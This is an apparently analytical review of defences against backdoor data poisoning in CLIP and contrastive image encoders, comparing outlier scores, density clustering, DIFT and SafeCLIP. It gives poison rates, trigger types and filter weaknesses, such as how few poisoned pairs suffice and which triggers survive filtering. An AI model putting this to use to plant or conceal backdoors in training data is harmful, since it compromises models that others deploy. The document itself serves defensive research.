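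SLOF should have weakened at much lower poison rates than it did. Its AUC is still 99.87% at a poison rate of 5%, where a poisoned pair has about 102 companions, and it falls to 63.00% only at 10%. Yet every poisoned neighbour contributes a ratio of about 1 to the average, which should lower the pair's score. With the invented distances above, a pair with no companions scores 1.67, but one with 14 companions scores only (14 × 1 + 2 × 1.67)/16 ≈ 1.08. With more than 16, all the ratios should be close to 1.

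At the 10% poisoning rate, raising k from 16 to 256 brings SLOF's AUC back up to 99.99%. This is consistent with the number of poisoned pairs in the batch, since each has about 205 others like it and its 256th neighbour must therefore be clean. But the neighbourhood then covers an eighth of the batch, so the comparison is no longer very local.

The simple account explains why a large k works at 10%, but not why a small k works at 5%. One possible reason is that the poison rate also affects the encoder, since Huang and colleagues compute the scores with an encoder trained on the poisoned data. At 0.01%, a training batch seldom contains two poisoned pairs, so the contrastive loss rarely pushes them apart. At 5%, a batch contains many, each with its own caption, and the loss rises when the model matches one pair's image to another's caption. This could spread the triggered images out.

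Uneven spacing within the cluster might also help. If one of a point's 16 neighbours has a k-distance one tenth of the point's own, and the other 15 have the same k-distance as the point, SLOF rises from 1 to about 1.56. But the neighbour in the denser spot would then get a low score, and there can be very few such points if the AUC is 99.87%. Both explanations are guesses. Measuring the distances between triggered images at each poison rate would test them fairly directly.

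The unexplained range may not matter much for an attack on a large web dataset, because five percent of the 2.3 million CC3M pairs is 115,000 and an attacker needs only a few hundred. It matters more for a small dataset in which one contributor could supply a large share of the examples.

### Larger batches and clean references

The instructions for Huang and colleagues' code, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms catalogue page *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, recommend making the batch as large as possible. A larger batch is more likely to contain neighbours for each clean image. For a clean photograph of a subject that appears 1,000 times in CC3M, a batch of 2,048 contains, on average, less than one other image of that subject. Unless the photograph lies near images of related subjects, it can look as isolated as a poisoned pair.

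A larger batch also supplies more poisoned neighbours, so the advice to enlarge it eventually fails if k stays at 16, the value in the example code. A poisoned pair would have about 16 poisoned companions in a batch of 160,000 at a poison rate of 0.01%, or in a batch of 16,000 at 0.1%. A defender who uses batches this large should also raise k.

The code's default settings rely on a random batch having the same poison rate as the full dataset. Users can also supply a separate reference set, and the instructions suggest a small clean one if the poison rate may not be low. A clean reference set removes the clustering problem because it contains no poisoned neighbours for a poisoned pair, however many the attacker has planted in the dataset. However, the defender needs data that is known to be clean and is varied enough to include neighbours for ordinary pairs.

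### Removing the densest clusters

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for tightly clustered embeddings instead. It studies models trained on images alone. Training makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and teaches the model to give them similar embeddings while separating them from other images. SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL are well-known versions of this method, although BYOL omits the separating step.

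Since there are no captions to falsify, the attacker puts the trigger only on images of the target class. In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a change in the strength of certain frequencies in the image. They trained SimCLR on poisoned data from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, and measured the average distance between images within each group. On a normalised scale, it was 0.0 for triggered images and at least 0.56 for every clean class. The 0.0 is presumably the smallest average in the comparison and doesn't mean the embeddings were identical.

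Their filter has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data.
2. Compute an embedding for every training image.
3. Group the embeddings with a density-based clustering method.
4. Remove the densest clusters and train again on the rest.

They mainly used DBSCAN for the grouping, which builds clusters out of points that have a minimum number of others within a fixed distance. They set the distance to 0.3 by plotting the images' average distances to their nearest neighbours in sorted order and finding where the curve bends most. They tried 30 and 100 for the minimum number.

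| Poison rate | Minimum number | Poisoned images caught | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

With 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned (500 images), the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time without a defence. The stricter setting missed about 100 of these, enough to preserve much of the backdoor. The looser setting missed about 17 but removed roughly 5,000 clean images.

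At the 5% rate, the stricter setting caught 97.8% of 2,500 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. About 55 poisoned images remained, fewer than the 100 in the 1% experiment, yet the backdoor was stronger than in that experiment. Its strength therefore depends on more than the number of missed images. It may also depend on which images are missed, since a density filter tends to miss those at the edge of the cluster.

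OPTICS, a related clustering method that is less sensitive to its settings, did much better at the 1% rate. It caught 99.6% of the poisoned images without removing any clean ones. However, it took 1.5 hours to process 50,000 images, while DBSCAN took about 10 seconds.

Li and colleagues also combined filtering with pruning, which removes the parts of the network that are most sensitive to small changes in their input. In the model where attack success was still 43.8% after filtering, pruning reduced it to 12.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

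### Dense, but not always far from clean images

A tight cluster of poisoned images can still lie close to clean ones. In the same paper, Li and colleagues found that poisoned images overlapped with clean images of the target class. They took clean test images of that class and looked up their nearest neighbours in a collection that had as many poisoned images as images from each class. For a MoCo model trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, about as many as came from the target class itself.

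The overlap is part of how these attacks work, because without captions, only the ordinary content of the poisoned images connects the trigger to the target class. As Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger, attack success rose and then collapsed because the model began to ignore the rest of the image. With SimCLR, a 5 × 5 patch succeeded 57% of the time and a 10 × 10 patch only 0.1%.

In CLIP, the false caption links the trigger to the target, so the triggered images don't need to resemble the target and can probably form a separate cluster more easily. The isolation that Huang and colleagues' method depends on may therefore be more typical of attacks on image-caption pairs than of attacks on images alone. Clean-label attacks on CLIP resemble Li and colleagues' attacks more closely.

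### Finding the cluster and spreading it out

DIFT (density-based identification and fine-tuning) intervenes while the encoder is still training. Zhu and colleagues built it for the same kinds of image-only models. After a training epoch (one pass through the data), it first computes an embedding for every image.

DIFT first finds the distance (the k-distance) from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole training set. Comparing all pairs would be slow, so it uses an approximate search called HNSW, which links nearby points in a graph and follows the links towards points closer to the image. DIFT then treats the images with the smallest k-distances as suspects.

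Some of these are clean images that lie in a crowded area. To remove them from the suspects, the defender supplies ten clean, labelled images of each class as anchors. DIFT measures a suspect's average distance to the ten anchors of every class and keeps the smallest average. A clean image should be close to the anchors of at least one class, while a poisoned image should be fairly far from all of them. A Gaussian mixture model then fits bell curves to these distances and separates the low values from the high ones, so nobody has to choose a threshold by hand. Images with high values remain suspects.

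DIFT repeats this at later epochs and keeps only the images that come up every time, until the list stops changing. The final list is short and contains few clean images, but it misses many of the poisoned ones. DIFT uses label spreading to find more of them. It labels the listed images as poisoned and the anchors as clean, leaves everything else unlabeled, and spreads the labels between images with similar embeddings. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this raised the share of poisoned images found from low to high, but it sometimes also flagged more clean images.

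By this time the encoder has already learned the backdoor. DIFT therefore fine-tunes it on the n images it has identified, with the loss

$$L_{ft} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of the i-th image. The first term falls as the embeddings move apart, which breaks up the cluster. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the embeddings from growing without limit. The small constant ε prevents numerical problems. After fine-tuning, training continues on the remaining data with the learning rate reset to its starting value.

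Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with two defences from Li and colleagues: DBSCAN filtering followed by retraining, and DBSCAN filtering combined with pruning. The table shows attack success for the frequency trigger on SimCLR at a 1% poison rate. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images here reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset | No defence | Filtering and retraining | Filtering and pruning | DIFT |
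|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |

Results for MoCo and BYOL were similar, and attack success with DIFT never exceeded 5.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points, with the largest losses on ImageNet-100.

The gap between 47.4% and 2.0% on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the advantage of DIFT's detector. Li and colleagues' DBSCAN filter left 43.8% attack success with one setting and 13.3% with the other, so the baseline depends heavily on tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT's attack success with DBSCAN's but not with that of the slower OPTICS, which had caught nearly every poisoned image in Li and colleagues' test.

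Fine-tuning also accounts for much of the effect. When Zhu and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, attack success stayed at 86.4%, even though they had found the poisoned images and dropped them partway through training. Training a new model on the filtered data avoids this problem because the new model starts without a backdoor, but it requires a second training run.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned images cluster. It bounds the distance between embeddings, and one step bounds the average distance between two randomly drawn training images by

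$$(1-\gamma^2)D + \frac{\gamma^2 D}{C}$$

where γ is the poison rate, D the largest possible distance between two images, and C the strength with which the trigger makes images alike. Both images are poisoned with probability γ², which is 0.0001 at a poison rate of 1%. Even an infinitely strong trigger would lower this bound by only 0.01%. The case for clustering at realistic poison rates therefore rests on the measured distances.

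The anchor results are also harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that poisoned images mix with clean images of the target class. If the two overlapped completely, a poisoned image would be close to that class's anchors and DIFT would classify it as clean. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' example, SimCLR on CIFAR-10, distance to the anchors separated poisoned from clean suspects well. This may be partly because DIFT applies the test only to images in the most crowded areas. Clean images there are probably near the centre of their class, and therefore unusually close to its anchors, which makes the poisoned ones easier to distinguish.

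### Density search on image-caption pairs

Zhu and colleagues' experiments didn't include captions and used a 1% poison rate throughout. A patch attack on CC3M can succeed at a hundredth of that rate, but the number of poisoned examples is closer, with 500 images in CIFAR-10 at 1% and 230 of CC3M's 2.3 million pairs at 0.01%. A defender searching all of CC3M would be looking for a cluster about half as large among 46 times as many images. If DBSCAN again removed 0.4% of the clean data, the defender would lose about 9,200 clean pairs to find at most 230 poisoned ones.

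The anchors are a bigger obstacle. CIFAR-10 needs 100 of them and CIFAR-100 needs 1,000, but a web dataset has no fixed list of classes from which to draw them. It also contains many dense groups unrelated to any attack, such as copies of one product photograph or the placeholders for deleted images. If the anchors include nothing similar, these groups meet DIFT's criteria for poison because they are dense and far from every anchor. A person could often tell them from a patch attack by looking at the images, since copies show the same picture while the photographs in a patch attack share only the patch.

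## How well the scores separate poisoned pairs, and what removing them achieves

Outlier scores computed in random batches don't require anchors or class labels, so a defender can apply them directly to a web dataset. Huang and colleagues tested them on CC3M under several kinds of attack. In the attacks that used false captions and a single trigger, SLOF and DAO ranked nearly every poisoned pair above nearly every clean one. Removing the top-ranked 10% of pairs and retraining then stopped most of the attacks.

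### The procedure

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. Use this model to compute the embeddings of all images and captions.
3. Draw random batches of 2,048 pairs. Within a batch, find each image's 16 nearest neighbours among the image and text embeddings and compute its score.
4. Rank all pairs by score.
5. Remove the top share, which was 10% in the main experiment.
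6. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

The score describes the image's position in embedding space, so the detector doesn't check whether the caption fits the image. The caption affects the score only indirectly, because it influenced the encoder during training and may be among the image's neighbours.

Huang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on their 2.3 million CC3M pairs, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. They tried five triggers besides the black-and-white patch. Nashville is a photo filter that changes the colours of the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly, Blend adds a faint picture of Hello Kitty, and SIG adds a regular wave pattern. BLTO uses a pattern that the attacker has optimised in advance. For each trigger, Huang and colleagues ran a coarse search for the lowest poison rate at which the attack worked well. This was 0.01% for the patch, or about 230 pairs,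 and 0.1% for the others, or about 2,300.

Each combination of attack and encoder probably had only one training run. The estimated total is 1,800 GPU-hours for nine types of attack on two encoders, at about 100 hours per run, which leaves no time for repeats.

### Detection on CC3M

The table gives the AUC of the three best scores, and the false positive rate at 95% detection for SLOF. Huang and colleagues don't report that rate for BLTO.

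| Attack | Poison rate | Attack success | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | False positives, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 0.25% |
| Nashville | 0.1% | 78.7% | 99.51% | 99.61% | 99.62% | 0.27% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 99.82% | 99.85% | 99.85% | 0.30% |
| Blend | 0.1% | 75.9% | 99.82% | 99.88% | 99.88% | 0.03% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% | 99.67% | 99.69% | 99.69% | 0.04% |
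| BLTO | 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.85% | 99.86% | 99.86% | – |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 100.0% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 0.06% |

With the patch, a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pairs (about 218) also flags about 5,750 clean pairs, or 26 for each poisoned one. With Blend, a threshold with the same detection rate flags about 2,185 poisoned pairs and about 690 clean ones. The difference is partly due to better ranking of the poisoned pairs and partly because the attacker planted ten times as many. Results were weaker for clean-label attacks, for attacks with several targets, and with a vision transformer as the encoder.

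DAO adds almost nothing here. Its AUC is within 0.01 percentage points of SLOF's for every attack in the table, and plain k-distance is at most 0.11 points behind. DAO has no clear advantage in false positive rate either. For the patch, the rates are 0.25% with SLOF, 0.28% with DAO and 0.32% with k-distance, while for WaNet k-distance does best. With only one trained model per attack, these gaps are too small to show which score is better. The choice of k also matters little, since all three scores were stable between k = 16 and k = 256.

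Correcting for density or dimensionality matters little if the poisoned images lie far from everything else. Isolation forest's performance suggests that they do, since it ignores neighbourhoods and still reaches an AUC between 99.35% and 99.95% on the same attacks. In this setting, a defender could use the k-distance and lose very little detection performance.

LID is the exception among the neighbour-based scores. Its AUC is 99.29% for the patch but only 43% to 61% for the five triggers at a 0.1% poison rate, where poisoned pairs usually share a batch with other poisoned pairs. For targeted poisoning its AUC is 80.60%, which may be because the attacker inserts the same image about 230 times, and a copy in the same batch, at distance zero, reduces the LID estimate to zero. About four in five poisoned pairs have no copy in their batch and can rank at the top, while the rest drop to the bottom.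 That would produce an AUC of about 80% and a false positive rate near 100% at 95% detection, consistent with the false positive rate of 99.97% that Huang and colleagues measured.

### Detectors built on other signs of poison

Huang and colleagues compared the outlier scores with three detectors that look for different signs:

- Cognitive Distillation searches each image for the smallest part that is enough to keep the model's output the same.
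- Anti-Backdoor Learning, or ABL, flags examples with a low loss early in training, on the theory that a model learns a trigger faster than ordinary content.
- SafeCLIP's detector compares each image with its own caption after a short period of training.

| Attack | SLOF | Isolation forest | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP's detector | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 99.73% | 97.17% | 83.42% | 27.86% |
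| Nashville | 99.61% | 99.35% | 98.33% | 46.37% | 61.69% |
| WaNet | 99.85% | 99.55% | 99.19% | 85.82% | 56.07% |
| Blend | 99.88% | 99.80% | 99.64% | 57.01% | 60.07% |
| SIG | 99.69% | 99.62% | 99.06% | 82.15% | 56.88% |
| BLTO | 99.86% | 99.81% | 97.60% | 84.25% | 58.88% |
| Targeted poisoning | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 81.71% | 55.37% |

Cognitive Distillation performs closest to the outlier scores. When both detect 95% of poisoned pairs, it has fewer false positives than SLOF for three of the attacks, but for the patch attack it flags 13.67% of clean pairs, compared with SLOF's 0.25%. It is also much slower, taking 11.2 hours on CC3M, while the outlier scores take about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Neither time includes training the encoder.

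Cognitive Distillation's good results also depend on reversing its score, an adjustment the outlier scores didn't need. In an ordinary classifier, the trigger alone is enough to preserve the model's output for a poisoned image, so the part of the image that Cognitive Distillation finds is unusually small. In CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that this part was unusually large, so they reversed the score. A defender who didn't know which pairs were poisoned could not have discovered from the suspect data that the score needed reversing.

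ABL's AUC of 27.86% for the patch means that poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Huang and colleagues point out that a pair's contrastive loss is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. But noise alone would push the AUC towards 50%, not below it. A likelier reason is that the model takes longer to learn a trigger it seldom sees. Until it does, a photograph of a dog with a caption about a banana has a high loss because the two don't match. The triggers with ten times as many poisoned pairs all gave an AUC above 50%, which fits this explanation.

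For isolation forest on targeted poisoning, Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 99.95% but a false positive rate of 9.46% at 95% detection. These figures are inconsistent. At that false positive rate, the 5% of poisoned pairs that are hardest to detect would each rank below at least 9.46% of clean pairs, which limits the AUC to about 99.5%. The two numbers may come from different runs.

### The same test on CC12M and RedCaps

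Huang and colleagues repeated the detection experiment on CC12M and on RedCaps, a collection of about 12 million image-caption pairs from Reddit. They kept the same poison rates and the ResNet-50. The table shows the AUC of SLOF.

| Trigger | CC3M | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 99.50% | 93.74% |
| Nashville | 99.61% | 99.85% | 99.40% |
| WaNet | 99.85% | 99.66% | 99.89% |
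| Blend | 99.88% | 99.83% | 99.93% |
| SIG | 99.69% | 99.67% | 99.91% |

The results on CC12M are about as good as on CC3M, so a fourfold increase in dataset size did little harm. Targeted poisoning on CC12M reached 99.98%. On RedCaps, the WaNet attack succeeded only 35.8% of the time, yet SLOF separated its poisoned pairs almost perfectly. An attack can apparently leave a clear mark on the embeddings without giving the attacker reliable control of the output.

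The only clear drop is for the patch on RedCaps, where DAO, k-distance, LID, isolation forest and Cognitive Distillation also scored between 93.2% and 94%. Cognitive Distillation works on parts of an image rather than on neighbours, so the cause is probably in the poisoned pairs or the encoder, and a better outlier score would be unlikely to fix the drop.

The same AUC can leave very different numbers of poisoned pairs in the dataset after filtering. Suppose one poisoned pair in eight looks exactly like a clean pair and the other seven stand out perfectly. The AUC is then 93.75%, and removing the top 10% of the ranking leaves about 11% of the poisoned pairs, or about 135 if there are 1,200 among 12 million. The AUC would also be 93.75% if every poisoned pair ranked just below the most unusual 6.25% of clean pairs, but the same removal would then catch them all. Huang and colleagues retrained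 models only on filtered CC3M, so their experiments don't settle which case is closer to the truth.

### Removing the top tenth and retraining

For CC3M, they ranked the pairs by DAO, discarded the top 10%, or about 230,000 pairs, and trained a new model on the rest. They compared the result with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which change the training instead of the dataset. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods. RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption from a random pool, which breaks the link between an image of a patched dog and its banana caption. SafeCLIP classifies some pairs as safe and trains the model to match images with their captions only on those pairs.

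RoCLIP and SafeCLIP also add training objectives that compare images with images and captions with captions, which tend to improve CLIP on their own. To make the comparison fairer, Huang and colleagues trained a second model on the filtered data with similar objectives. The table shows attack success on ImageNet, and its last row gives the range of zero-shot accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering | Filtering and added objectives |
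|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nashville | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Blend | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| SIG | 67.3% | 48.2% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
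| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Accuracy* | *16.2–17.1%* | *12.2–15.2%* | *16.5–17.6%* | *15.8–16.7%* | *17.4–17.9%* |

Against the patch trigger, filtering reduced attack success from 100% to 0.0% and accuracy from 17.0% to 16.2%. SafeCLIP did equally well against the patch but failed against several other triggers. RoCLIP suppressed more of them but lowered accuracy by about four points in most cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute RoCLIP's lower performance to wrong matches between images and captions from the pool. Filtering has an advantage in this comparison because it uses two full training runs, while the other methods use one.

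The results for targeted poisoning look the most dramatic but are the weakest evidence, because Huang and colleagues picked a single image at random for this attack. The 100% and 0% figures each describe what a model did with one image.

The AUC limits how many poisoned pairs can have escaped removal. With the patch, an average of 0.14% of clean pairs rank above a poisoned one. Any poisoned pair that escaped has roughly 10% of the clean pairs above it, so at most about 1.4% of the 230 poisoned pairs, or three, can have escaped. For the Nashville filter, the same calculation gives a limit of about 90 of the 2,300 poisoned pairs. Any that remained may be why that attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time.

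On the same filtered data, the added objectives reduced the 9.6% to 0.3%, and the 15.0% for three targets to 0.2%, so the poisoned pairs that survived filtering aren't the whole explanation. It is unclear how much of this reduction the objectives would have achieved without filtering, because Huang and colleagues didn't train a model with them on the unfiltered dataset.

### How much to remove

In Huang and colleagues' histograms of DAO scores, most poisoned pairs lie beyond the 10% line and most clean ones before it. The plots' axes extend below zero, but DAO as defined can't be negative, so the plots presumably show a transformed score, such as its logarithm. A defender therefore couldn't copy a threshold from them.

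Huang and colleagues varied the share of pairs they removed from 1% to 10%. Removing 1%, or about 23,000 pairs, was enough to stop the patch attack. This is several times the number a defender has to discard to catch 95% of the poison. They write that 5% is sufficient for other kinds of triggers, but the Nashville filter and the three-target attack kept some of their effect even at 10%. A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so 10% seems safer if the loss of clean data is tolerable.

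Filtering caused a tolerable loss of accuracy in these experiments. Across the nine attacks, the change ranged from −1.0 to +0.5 points, and average accuracy fell from 16.6% to 16.4%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that CC3M contains a considerable share of noisy pairs that contribute little to training. The placeholders for deleted photographs are one example.

Testing this idea would require a comparison with a model trained on a random 90% of the data, which they don't report. Losing any tenth of CC3M might cost equally little. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran this kind of control for a filter of their own. They used CC3M-100K, a much smaller version of CC3M, and an attack called BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger. They averaged each result over three training runs:

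| Pairs removed | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| Chosen at random | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| The same number, chosen by their filter | 0.06% | 58.3% |

Removing pairs at random did not reduce accuracy, so unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that a filter has found worthless pairs. Random removal also barely weakened the attack, which supports the claim that filtering improves security. The same would be expected for the patch on CC3M, where removing a random tenth of the dataset would leave about 207 of the 230 poisoned pairs.

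### Models with 17% accuracy as stand-ins for strong ones

Huang and colleagues' models, trained on 2.3 million pairs, classify about 17% of ImageNet photographs correctly without labelled examples. This is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes and about what one can expect from that much data, but it is too inaccurate for deployment. Radford and colleagues' best model reached about 76% after training on 400 million pairs.

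Accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2% after filtering for the patch, but this may be only variation between training runs. The accuracy of the nine poisoned models in the table ranges from 16.2% to 17.1%, even though they share at least 99.9% of their training data.

A weak model also has less accuracy to lose when filtering removes useful training data. Among clean images, an outlier filter is most likely to discard those of rare subjects, and a strong model would have learned more from them than a weak one. On Stanford Cars, a test with 196 types of car, the poisoned models got between 1.0% and 1.4% of images right without labelled examples, when guessing would give 0.5%. Their accuracy was about the same after filtering, but it had little room to fall.

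Linear probing, a more sensitive test, trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of labelled images. It measures how much useful information the embeddings contain, even if the model can't connect it to a caption. For the patch, accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 17.0% to 16.6%, and the average over seven datasets fell from 57.9% to 57.7%. Most other attacks showed similarly small changes. The exception was the attack with three triggers and one target, where the average fell from 57.3% to 54.2% and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.2% to 68.0%. Huang and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the rest, but a three-point loss in the average is too large to ignore, even though it may reflect one unlucky training run.

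It is even harder to predict how well detection would work with a stronger encoder. Such an encoder would probably group clean images of rare subjects more sensibly, which should reduce false positives. But it might also represent the dog in a patched photograph more faithfully, placing the image closer to clean photographs of dogs and making it harder to detect. The available results don't show a clear trend. For the patch attack, the model had an accuracy of 27.1% on CC12M, with a detection AUC of 99.50%, and 29.9% on RedCaps, with a detection AUC of 93.74%. The two datasets also differ in content, and both accuracies are far below 76%.

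### A test by another group

Li, Xiao and colleagues also ran Huang and colleagues' detector on CC3M-100K and got a very different result. It caught 4.8% of the patch attack's poisoned pairs and flagged 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking pairs at random. It flagged no pairs for targeted poisoning. It caught an average of 7.4% of poisoned examples across 19 attacks, many of them on other kinds of models and data.

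Li, Xiao and colleagues' measurements of the patch attack's success are too coarse to add much. They report that success fell by 62.5 points after filtering with this detector, which missed 95% of the poison, but by only 37.5 points after filtering with their own method, which caught all of it. Both drops are multiples of 12.5 points, as they would be if the test used eight images.

The detection figures are harder to dismiss, and the choice of encoder could explain them. In Li, Xiao and colleagues' threat model, the defender uses public pretrained encoders to filter the data before training. An encoder that wasn't trained on the trigger is unlikely to place patched photographs far from clean ones, so a dog with a small checkered square would still sit near other dogs. A filter that compares each image with its own caption would do well here, because a dog doesn't match a caption about a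 banana. In the same test, a filter of this kind caught 97.4% of the patch attack's poisoned pairs while removing 4.55% of the clean ones.

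## Which encoder supplies the embeddings, and when

Huang and colleagues first train a model on the whole suspect dataset, poison included, then use its embeddings to filter the data before training the final model. The first run roughly doubles the compute needed for training. The outlier scores may work only because of this run, which would explain why the same detector did no better than chance in Li, Xiao and colleagues' test.

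### What the encoder learns from the poison

Training on the poison teaches the encoder what *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) calls a shortcut from the trigger to the target caption. For a patched dog with a banana caption, this should reverse both of the distances that a filter can measure:

| Encoder | Patched dog and other dogs | Patched dog and its banana caption |
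|---|---|---|
| Never saw the trigger | close | far apart |
| Learned the trigger | far apart | close |

The two main kinds of filter therefore need different encoders. Scoring images as outliers should work best with an encoder that has learned the trigger, while comparing each image with its own caption should work only with an encoder that hasn't learned it yet.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) illustrates how strongly a learned trigger can dominate an embedding. The method masks more and more of an image and computes an embedding at each step. With a clean image, the embedding changes gradually. With a triggered image and a backdoored encoder, the embeddings stay close together until the mask suppresses the trigger, then jump. Triggers seem to dominate in ordinary classifiers too. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*,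 found that images from clean-label attacks had an unusually low loss after five epochs, because the trigger had become a dominant feature.

This evidence is indirect because neither paper measures how far a patched image lies from its neighbours before and after the encoder trains on the poisoned data.

### The cost of the first training run

Huang and colleagues say training one model takes about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 400 on CC12M. They advertise a detection time of 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour, which is only about 1% of the compute a defender needs on CC3M before the final training can start. Training a final model of the same size on the remaining data takes another 90 GPU-hours, for a total of about 191, compared with 100 for training once without filtering. The method's project page describes it as highly scalable but doesn't mention the first training run.

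The first model can differ from the final one. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 for the filtering run, which gave them better detection than a vision transformer. If the final model is much larger, training both would take far less than twice the compute of training the final model alone.

Training the first model on a random tenth of CC3M would save more compute, but that tenth would contain only about 23 of the 230 poisoned pairs. The encoder might not learn the trigger from so few, and would then be unlikely to separate patched images from clean ones.

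The defender could also stop the first run early. Huang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, at about 3.3 GPU-hours per epoch. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) reports that at a poison rate of 0.01%, one ordinary epoch makes poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones by image-caption similarity. If the encoder learns the trigger that fast, a few epochs might be enough for an outlier score too. But in Huang and colleagues' test of Anti-Backdoor Learning, pairs with the patch usually still had a higher loss than clean ones early in training, which suggests that the encoder learns the trigger more slowly. An encoder is also bad at grouping related clean images after one epoch, so its false positive rate could be high. DIFT searches for clusters during training, but on small datasets without captions and at a poison rate of 1%.

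### Filtering before the encoder has learned the trigger

SafeCLIP, Yang and colleagues' defence, avoids a full run on the poisoned pairs. It trains the encoders just enough to tell whether an image fits its caption:

1. For five epochs, train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Photographs of dogs gather in one region and captions about bananas in another, with nothing to connect a particular image to its caption.
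2. Train on all pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss for one epoch, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This connects large groups, such as dog photographs and dog captions, but should have little effect on a rare false pair.
3. Compute the similarity between each image and its caption, and fit two bell curves to the results. Pairs with a probability above 90% of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set. All others form the risky set.
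4. Train with the CLIP loss on the safe set only. Continue training on the risky set's images and captions separately.
5. After each epoch, recompute the similarities and let slightly more pairs into the safe set.

The first step is risky because training on images alone can pull images with the same trigger together. To reduce this risk, Yang and colleagues match an altered copy of each image with the original's nearest neighbour in a random pool, whereas SimCLR matches two altered copies of the same image. For a dog image with a trigger patch, the nearest neighbour is probably another dog image. When they left out the pool, the success rate of targeted poisoning rose from 0% to between 12.5% and 25%, depending on the dataset, which is two to four successful attacks on 16 target images.

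The length of the warm-up matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues counted how many poisoned pairs entered the safe set after different warm-ups, again with targeted poisoning:

| Epochs on images and captions separately | CLIP epochs at the low rate | Poisoned pairs in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% |

Before any CLIP training, the similarity between an image and its caption means little because nothing has aligned the two encoders. After two CLIP epochs, even at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, the model has already begun to learn the false pairs. A backdoor patch on varied photographs may take longer to learn than a single image that the attacker repeats many times, so backdoored pairs could stay detectable for longer.

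On a sample of a million CC3M pairs, the safe set started at 11.4% of the data and grew to about 80% after 64 epochs. Lowering the probability threshold from 90% to 50% would have admitted 45.2% of the data at the start, but with a poison rate about 17 times as high.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on CC3M, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of the patch attack from 100% to 0%, of WaNet from 96% to 0% and of Blend from 100% to 0.3%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary training. In Huang and colleagues' later test, SafeCLIP stopped the patch attack, but Blend still succeeded 53.6% of the time. The two tests used different poison rates, and Yang and colleagues took the poisoned captions from the dataset instead of writing them from templates. It isn't clear which difference matters.

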